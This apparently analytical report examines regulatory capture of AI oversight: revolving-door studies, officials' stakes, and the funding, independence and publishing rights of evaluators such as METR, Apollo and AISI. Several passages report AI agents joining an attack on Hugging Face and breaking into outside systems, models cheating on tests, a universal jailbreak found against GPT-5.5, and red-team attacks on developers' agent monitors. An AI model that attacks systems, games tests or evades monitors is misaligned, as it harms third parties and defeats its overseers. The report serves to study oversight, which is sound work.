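The drafters may instead have followed their reading of the law. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination may not fit that definition, because a weak model can also discriminate, for example by ranking job applicants unfairly, and other parts of the Act cover many such uses. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the critics have a legal argument too, and the drafters could have read it either way in good faith.

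Political pressure could also explain the change made in March 2025. Vice President JD Vance had criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris that February, and the drafters might have softened the Code because they expected trouble with Washington, whether or not a company had asked them to. The American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to object to the Code, which was too late to explain the March change.

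The companies didn't get all they wanted. The final Code still requires independent outside testing of the most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified testers. Google signed but worried that parts of the Code could expose trade secrets and slow model releases in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

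A company can win concessions and still dislike the result, so Meta's refusal doesn't prove that the industry failed to weaken the Code. The companies' written comments on the December draft would be more informative. If several companies asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and the drafters' notes show that the drafters agreed because of those requests, the companies influenced the clause. If the drafters had decided on the change before the comments arrived, the comments can't have caused it, and the investigator would have to look at earlier meetings.

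## People who move between developers and government

Tino Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the expert group whose June 2025 report shaped California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the law that September. A year later Cuéllar was the company's head of global affairs and represented it at a meeting King Charles held in Scotland, according to The National. Whether or not he had such a job in mind while he worked on the report, Anthropic would have had good reason to hire him, because he knew the subject and had already recommended the kind of law the company supports.

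The *revolving door* is the movement of people, in either direction, between an industry and the bodies that regulate it. Birhane and colleagues found ten AI cases in news reports, which show that such moves happen. To study why they happen and whether they change decisions, economists have used many more cases from other agencies.

### Why officials and companies want each other

An official may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there. If so, we would expect her to favour likely employers over other companies, especially when they are hiring or when she is about to leave. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites a finding that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later took industry jobs increased their support for the industry by nearly 11 per cent in their last year in office.

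An official who wants an industry job may be tough on companies, rather than lenient, to show employers how good she is. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator would rather hire a government lawyer who keeps beating the firm than one who gives up easily. If so, we would expect officials who later get industry jobs to be stricter while in government than colleagues who stay.

Governments may hire from developers simply because few people elsewhere know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Britain's AISI, for example, chose Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. If expertise is the whole explanation, officials with industry ties should decide cases the same way as equally skilled colleagues without those ties.

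Agencies may also encourage these moves. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, traced the first job that every former Japanese civil servant took after leaving government. Large companies wanted senior officials from the powerful economic ministries, and those that hired them later received more government loans. But roughly half of the officials went to public corporations or non-profits, often ones with government contracts. Incerti thinks ministries create these jobs to attract recruits who would otherwise avoid the civil service because it pays badly. People he interviewed at companies often thought former officials lacked technical skill, but few people would say that of AI testers.

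### What employers pay for

Connections are worth a lot to lobbyists. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist still knew how Congress worked but had lost a contact. The lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent and stayed down. The fall was larger when the senator had held powerful committee seats.

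Some of that loss may reflect knowledge, because knowing what a particular senator thinks is useless once he leaves office. The other 76 per cent of the revenue didn't depend on the senator. The study also measured what clients paid, and they may pay for access that doesn't change any votes.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied decisions by examiners at the US patent office, many of whom leave for the law firms that file patent applications. For over a million applications, they recorded which examiner made the decision, which firm had filed the application and where the examiner later worked. Within each speciality, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from a favourite firm.

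Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 60 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 68 to 71 from her future employer. Other inventors later cited these patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests they were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt that the firms had just hired examiners who already liked their work. The examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped for a job. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, an area where they often ended up working, whereas examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. A firm's later decision to hire them can't explain this, because they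 had chosen their universities before they judged any applications.

Patent examiners may go easy on a firm they hope to join, even if it has promised them nothing. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that the prospect of such a job may also make examiners work harder, so banning these moves could do harm.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 of them in 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. The lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher, which fits the idea that they were showing off their skill, though some subgroups fitted the opposite explanation, that lawyers go easy to win jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the result doesn't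 show how lawyers treated particular defendants. A lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on the clients of the one firm she wanted to join.

AI officials could resemble either group. A tester who finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed shows a skill that the developer's safety team would want in a new hire. An official who decides whether to fine a developer or block its model is more like a patent examiner, because the company benefits directly from a lenient decision.

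### Turning down a pay rise

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll records to estimate how many people still in government are thinking about their next job, which studies of people who have left can't show. Federal officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, are barred from contacting their old agency on behalf of a new employer for a year after they leave. An official who wants to keep her job options open might therefore turn down a promotion that would raise her pay to the threshold.

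They examined about 22 million yearly salary records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including several that regulate finance. To measure a cluster, they drew a smooth curve through the agency's other salaries. On average across the 33 agencies, the pay band just above the threshold had 49 per cent fewer people than the curve predicted, presumably because the missing people had held their pay down.

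That figure describes officials who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold. Its implications for junior staff, whose pay is far below the threshold, are less clear. The officials gave up about $6,400 on average. Kalmenovitz and colleagues put this at 7.4 per cent of the average salary, but it is only about 3.7 per cent of the 2021 threshold. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted the better-paid ones.

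The SEC's staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers who already earned more than the threshold then had worse job prospects outside government, and they brought more enforcement actions. This suggests that their better prospects before the change had made them lenient.

This result and deHaan and colleagues' finding that lawyers who left had been tougher can both be true if the ablest lawyers are tough and get the most job offers, but each eases off a little when an offer looks likely. Suppose an able lawyer usually wins 70 per cent of her cases, but 65 per cent while she is hoping for a job, and her colleague wins 50 per cent. She still looks tough compared with her colleague, but she has become softer than she was, and only that change is evidence of capture.

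### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead its AI testing centre, then called CAISI. On 23 April Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had instead chosen Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to Mitchell, Burns was still going through the joining process. A Commerce official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

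The Washington Post's unnamed sources gave a different account, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said Burns started on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Some senior people at the White House reportedly hadn't known he had been chosen. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal.

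Burns was removed before he had time to favour anyone, and his removal counts against the idea that Anthropic controlled the centre. It is poor evidence that the White House objects to industry ties in general, since it had given its top AI posts to two technology investors, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. The administration had a particular quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and which the Defense Secretary had declared a risk to the military's supply chain.

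Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

### What an official owns

Burns's stock matters because an official with shares in a developer has a direct interest in what the government does to it. Charles-Cadogan argues that even the hope of future shares can have this effect. He treats a regulator's chance to join a company as an option worth

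max(αV − K, 0)

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and an official who joins it would receive 0.001 per cent of that value but give up $1 million by leaving government. The move is then worth $4 million to her. If a lenient decision raises the company's value by a tenth, the move is worth $4.5 million.

Companies usually grant new employees shares worth a fixed sum at the current price. If a developer's value rose before an official joined it, she would get fewer shares and gain nothing from the rise. An official who already owns shares gains from any rise, so what she owns while in office may matter more than where she hopes to work next.

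David Sacks, the best-known case, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was a part-time government employee, which let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. American officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency and another for AI, and he and his firm sold many of their holdings. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and government service had cost him money.

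The waivers show that Sacks had a conflict of interest and that the White House thought it acceptable, but not that it affected his advice. An investor in small AI companies would gain from light rules, and from defeating the kind of rules Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting, whose costs fall hardest on small companies. But plenty of people without such investments hold the same views. To tell whether his investments influenced his advice, one would look at what he said about AI rules before he bought the stakes, and at how he advised the President when his investments and principles conflicted.

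He left the adviser's post in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, left at the end of June. He gave no reason but said he would keep working on the challenges AI poses for America, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

### Officials who left for developers

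Former officials have joined several AI companies. An official can treat a company leniently in the hope of a job there only if the company already exists and she has some power over it, so the last column shows what each person could have done for the company while in office.

| Person | Public role | Role at the company | Opportunity to favour it in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cédric O | French digital minister until May 2022 | Adviser to Mistral and founding shareholder | None. Mistral was founded in 2023. |
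| George Osborne | British finance minister until July 2016 | Leads OpenAI's work with national governments, a post announced in December 2025 | Hardly any. OpenAI was seven months old when he left. |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from October 2025 | His government set up AISI and decided against early AI legislation. |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff until July 2024 | Anthropic's regional policy leader | The same as Sunak's, as his adviser |
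| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI | She oversaw the institute's testing agreements. |
| Tino Cuéllar | Co-leader of California's expert report, June 2025 | Anthropic's head of global affairs | He helped write recommendations that shaped SB 53. |

The worry about O and Osborne is therefore what they could do for their companies after leaving office. O had paid €176 for a founding stake in Mistral that the French press valued at about €23 million in late 2023. That autumn he sat on the French government's committee on generative AI and argued publicly that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. France, Germany and Italy were then resisting binding rules for general-purpose models. France's ethics authority had placed three-year restrictions on O's lobbying of former colleagues,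 and he said he had complied. President Macron wanted a French AI champion, so France might have taken the same position without O.

OpenAI hired Osborne more than nine years after he left the Treasury, well beyond the two years for which British rules restrict former ministers. He said he thought OpenAI was the most exciting and promising company in the world. His knowledge of the Treasury is now rather old, so the company is probably paying for his contacts and reputation. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' results suggest that his contacts could be valuable, but don't show that ministers will do what he asks.

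Sunak and Booth-Smith had power over AI policy when Anthropic was already a leading developer. The British watchdog on jobs taken after leaving government told Sunak not to lobby the government for his new employers until two years after he left office, and he said he would give his pay to charity. In office he had argued against rushing to regulate AI. That position helped every developer, so it doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic, though a politician hoping for a job in the industry might also have taken it.

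Kelly's case comes closest to the patent study. Her institute reached agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and only Anthropic later hired her. If Anthropic's agreement were much softer than OpenAI's, that would be worth investigating. Comparing them may have become harder, because Khanna's letter cites reports that the centre has removed documents about its testing agreements. Nobody has shown a clear difference between the two agreements, and even if there was one, it might have an innocent cause, such as one company's lawyers bargaining harder.

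Cuéllar wrote his report with two other leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They signed the same recommendations, so his prospects at Anthropic can't easily explain the text. An early draft with his comments would be better evidence of what he personally wanted.

### Why a list of moves can't show capture

The table contains only people who moved, so it cannot show whether they were more lenient than officials who stayed. Suppose that 40 officials deal with AI, that ten of them later join developers, and that six of those ten made lenient decisions. If 18 of the 30 who stayed were also lenient, the rate is 60 per cent in both groups. The table also leaves out officials who were lenient toward a developer but never got the job they hoped for.

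Even if the ten had been more lenient than the others, either of two innocent explanations described by Kalmenovitz and colleagues could have applied. Lenient decisions may attract offers that the official never sought, and companies may prefer to hire people who already agree with them. A company may also hire a former regulator because it expects trouble, which can make the hire seem to have caused whatever the agency does next.

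A better study would compare the same officials before and after a job prospect appears, and compare that change with the change among colleagues who had no such prospect. Let A be the share of contested decisions that go the developer's way among officials with a prospect, and B the same share among their colleagues. The effect of the prospect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose A rises from 50 to 62 per cent and B from 50 to 55. The five-point rise among the colleagues reflects whatever affected everyone, such as a new president or better evidence about the models. The remaining seven points of A's rise are the estimated effect of the prospect. An official who had always been lenient would add nothing to that estimate.

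The investigator also needs to know when the prospect of a job arose. Senior American officials have to notify their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a private job, so the notice gives a date. But they must then generally stay out of matters that affect that employer, so there may be no later decisions to study. It would be better to use an earlier event that improved some officials' chances of being hired, such as a developer opening a large office in Washington. The investigator could then compare officials who have the skills the developer wants with colleagues who don't.

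### Are there enough AI officials?

There are far too few contested decisions at present to detect whether job prospects influence officials. Suppose that half of these decisions go the developer's way and that a job prospect raises this by ten percentage points, which is within the range of 8 to 11 points for patent examiners in the example above. A study would need about 784 decisions in each of the four groups, or over 3,100 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A testing centre that made 50 such decisions a year would take more than 60 years to reach that total. The number needed is even higher because decisions by the same official tend to resemble each other.

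Studies of the revolving door have used more data than a small AI testing centre could quickly provide. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on over a million patent applications. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of the Bush and Obama administrations, began with more than 15,000 officials and found 692 who became lobbyists, about 6.5 per cent of those who left. If 20 people left an AI testing centre, that rate would produce one or two lobbyists, though many more would presumably take technical jobs at developers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues dropped any agency with fewer than 1,000 salary records near the pay threshold they studied. A centre with 50 employees near that threshold, each adding one record a year, would need 20 years to reach 1,000.

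CAISI is hard to study for other reasons too. Burns had four days in office and Fall three months, which is too short for a before-and-after comparison. The centre can't block a model, and teams usually do the testing, so it is hard to attribute a result to one person. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so outsiders can't see whether its findings have become less critical.

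Enforcement of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act should eventually produce more decisions. Researchers could combine them if the agencies recorded which official handled each case and assigned similar cases at random, as the patent office does. The cases would still be hard to compare because they fall under different laws, and collecting enough of them would take years.

Until then, investigators will have to use process tracing on single decisions. If a tester left to join a developer, the evidence might be two drafts of an evaluation, where the first describes a dangerous ability and the second leaves it out. The investigator would then need to know who removed it, what reason they gave, and whether the tester had already talked to the developer about a job.

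## Who pays for the research and testing that overseers rely on

A tester who doesn't want to work for a developer may still need its help. Government testing centres don't build frontier models, so they rely on the companies to provide them and explain how each one works. The centres also rely on outside researchers and non-profits, many of whom need the same companies' models, computing power or money.

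### Money, access and jobs

A research group that gets half its budget from a developer might avoid publishing anything that could end the grant. Public funding would remove that temptation, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to show the group anything. In April 2026, for example, experts at Britain's publicly funded AISI took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

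Researchers may also hope for a job at a frontier developer. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The median American professor in those subjects earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim worries that anyone able to criticise the companies well will end up working for them. A law forcing developers to open their models to testers wouldn't close that pay gap.

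### What happens after a donation

The best evidence on funding comes from outside AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied American federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Large companies often give to charity through foundations, which must list their grants on tax forms. The researchers matched those grants with comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies. These grants are legal but hard to trace, so an official who reads a charity's comment will usually take it for an independent opinion.

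They found that soon after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. When both commented on a rule, the recent recipient's comments were closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When recent recipients had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments.

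A correlation between grants and opinions would be much weaker evidence of influence than a change in opinion after a grant. A carmaker might fund a road-safety charity because both already want harder driving tests. Their comments would then match even if the money had no effect, but they would also have matched before the grant.

Long-standing agreement can't explain a change that begins only after the grant and doesn't occur at similar charities without one. The same logic applies when comparing officials who have a job prospect with colleagues who don't.

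The timing could still have an innocent explanation. The carmaker might give money because it knows a rule is coming and the charity already shares its view of that rule. The grant might also pay for staff to write comments the charity already wanted to send, much as Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists help legislators who share their goals. In both cases the agency hears the company's view more often than it otherwise would, from a source it wrongly believes is separate from the company.

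The result about agencies is weaker because, as Love found, they often discuss a comment and leave the rule unchanged.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. This giving, which is not reported as political, is 2.5 times what companies give each year through their political action committees and 35 per cent of what they spend on federal lobbying.

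Company funding could therefore have influenced some of the AI comments that Tran and colleagues classified as coming from civil society. A researcher would need a list of the developers' grants to check, but American companies don't have to publish the grants they make directly rather than through a foundation.

### Who funds AI research

Wei and colleagues' interviewees often named university funding as a channel of influence, but it is hard to establish how much AI research is funded by companies. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues examined papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share with industry funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020. Their data end in 2022, before most of the present boom, and cover only declared funding, which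 leaves out free computing power and co-authors employed by companies.

Even a current figure would be weak evidence for or against capture, because most AI papers, such as those on faster image recognition, have no bearing on regulation. It would be more useful to know who funds the academics who advise governments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla looked at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They didn't test whether that money had changed anyone's conclusions.

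Developers also pay for outside research on their own products. In August, Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for independent studies of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees receive money, access to models and technical support, and they publish their work openly. Anthropic has promised them full independence, but a grantee who publishes findings that embarrass the company, such as evidence that Claude harms lonely people, would still have to ask it for a second grant.

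Philanthropy can replace company money, though it often comes from a few very large donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

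### The case against METR

Investments like his prompted the dispute over METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR advises the EU's AI Office under a paid contract and has a partnership with AISI, which also funds it, so both European overseers rely on it to some extent. METR used to describe its role more modestly. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anyone.

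In his September post, which Townhall printed, Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and that it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It also takes no payment for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But it does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. If a developer stopped providing them, METR's work would become more expensive, and if it withdrew access, METR could no longer test the developer's unreleased models.

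METR's ban covers developers' employees but not their investors. The best-documented example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of money, and Tallinn is that fund's main donor. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round, which the company announced in May 2021. Erickson's Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), incorrectly names Moskovitz as the lead investor, though he did take part in the round.

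The critics missed other investors with links to METR. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined the same round, and his organisation Schmidt Sciences funds METR. The trading firm Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, and people at the firm have given to METR. So Sacks is right at least that several of the investors, or people close to them, also give to METR. METR also names many donors with no known stake in Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. If the list gave amounts, it would show how much METR could lose by offending any one donor.

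The claim about Moskovitz is weaker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass, who argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through his foundation Good Ventures and through Coefficient Giving. Protos didn't verify this. METR's list includes neither organisation, but it does include pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors.

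Forbes put the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. If a damning report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the charity that holds the shares would lose about $770 million, more than ten times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months. The holder of such a stake would have a strong financial motive to prefer lenient reports. Moskovitz says all the shares are in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Carpenter and Moss would add that a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

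Personal ties between evaluators and developers are easy to find. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. In 2023, the year METR became independent, Christiano became a trustee of the body that chooses part of Anthropic's board, a post he left in 2024.

Holden Karnofsky helped found Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He and three others wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which METR then reviewed. Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with him at Open Philanthropy. They belong to the network of safety researchers that Ahmed and her colleagues described, in which people on both sides of an evaluation have often known each other for years.

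### What METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic

If those ties protected Anthropic, METR's reports should be gentler on it than on OpenAI. METR's best-known finding this year embarrassed OpenAI. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In June METR had also tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails the rest. Its success rate is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, 60 per cent if it counts as failure, and 75 per cent if METR excludes those 20 tasks.

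OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve that post before METR could publish it. To its credit, the company approved an awkward result, but readers can't tell what it would have blocked. METR had tested the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same condition and judged it a low-risk improvement.

There are comparable findings about Anthropic. In a February risk report, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since. According to thezvi, in its October review of a different part of Anthropic's August report, METR again questioned the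 method but accepted that the risk was low.

METR's report of 5 November makes it harder to argue that METR criticises Anthropic's work but approves it anyway. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at the company. Anthropic has promised stronger security by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up (80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

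Cotra, Karnofsky's former colleague, said publicly that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So METR doesn't seem to have looked for evidence to fit a conclusion it already held.

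But the finding may not have hurt Anthropic much. It came out as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. It also supported Amodei's case for a slower pace. The May review is better evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from being told that it had miscounted a survey.

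METR's updates for 2026, up to 5 November, list six reviews or tests of Anthropic's work and two of OpenAI's. These counts exclude the Hugging Face report and don't measure how harsh each item was. Two similar exercises offer the fairest comparison. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent and also found a number of vulnerabilities.

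METR published its report on Hugging Face about six weeks after the attack. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and METR was still investigating those incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That difference in timing needs explaining, though METR may simply have started the Anthropic investigation later. If its report on Anthropic is much softer than the one on OpenAI, for incidents of similar gravity, Sacks will have better evidence than a list of donors.

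### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month committed the companies to independent auditors.

Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and pays for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Suppose Accenture earned $20 million from evaluating Anthropic and $200 million from selling Claude to its clients. It could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract over a harsh report, but it would think carefully before risking the $200 million from Claude sales.

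Anthropic has since given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the access that its own risk-assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Anthropic doesn't pay for this work because METR has a rule against taking payment for risk assessments.

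OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of groups but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get an employee's level of access.

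In every case the company picked its evaluator. That can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest and nobody asks for a favour. Suppose five groups put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and the company hires the one that says 1. The public then hears the lowest estimate.

No federal law makes a company keep an evaluator, either. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. OpenAI could drop Apollo just by not inviting it back when the four months end.

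### Publishing against the host's wishes

Evaluators' rights to publish have varied a lot, even for the same evaluator in the same year.

| Work | What the evaluator may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A summary, once OpenAI approves it | The whole post |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, spring 2026 | Its own findings, with no editorial control by the companies | Non-public evidence |
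| METR's study of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Its overall conclusions on risk, and whether they depended on redacted material | Any non-public information |
| SecureBio's narrow biosafety reviews for Anthropic | Results, with Anthropic's permission | The results |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, and its opinion of any redaction | Only a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
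| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

In the November study, METR could publish its overall view of the risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and admitted that readers would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason if true, but only people who have seen the redacted pages can judge whether it is.

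The embedded team's terms are the best of the six for an evaluator who wants to publish something its host dislikes. Anthropic has given up the right to block a report and can remove only material in a short list of categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Under these terms, METR could, for example, publish a finding that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, even if the company objected.

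They would work even better if someone outside the company settled disputes about what belongs in each category. "Details about model architecture" could cover much of the evidence on why a model is dangerous. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could read the full text and decide within a fixed number of days. The evaluator would also need funding from outside the company and access for a set term, so that the company couldn't punish an unfavorable report by ending either.

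Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers who see several such refusals on one subject will at least know to be suspicious about it.

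Outside evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If he is right, evaluators who are free to publish their findings could still hear very little from employees that is worth including.

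## How the oversight bodies are designed

Evaluators with good publishing rights usually have them because a developer agreed to them, and the developer can offer worse terms next time. Public bodies have more lasting rules, but their designers may have chosen rules that favour the companies. *Organisational capture* works through an oversight body's staff, budget, information or procedures. It lets an industry influence who makes decisions and what they know, so the industry doesn't need to win every argument.

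### Seven questions

Most of the openings for organisational capture show up in the answers to seven questions:

1. Who appoints the body's leaders, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who writes the standards it applies?
4. Can it compel a developer to give it access?
5. Can it publish its findings without permission?
6. Can it punish a developer?
7. What jobs may its staff take next?

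An oversight body's powers work in combination. An agency that can fine developers but can't inspect their models will seldom know when to fine them. A tester that has full access to a model but can't publish results or penalize the developer depends on the developer to act on its findings.

The table gives short answers for six bodies or schemes. A dash means that nobody has announced a rule.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders? | Who pays? | Who writes the standards? | Can it compel access? | Can it publish? | Can it punish? | What limits its staff's next jobs? |
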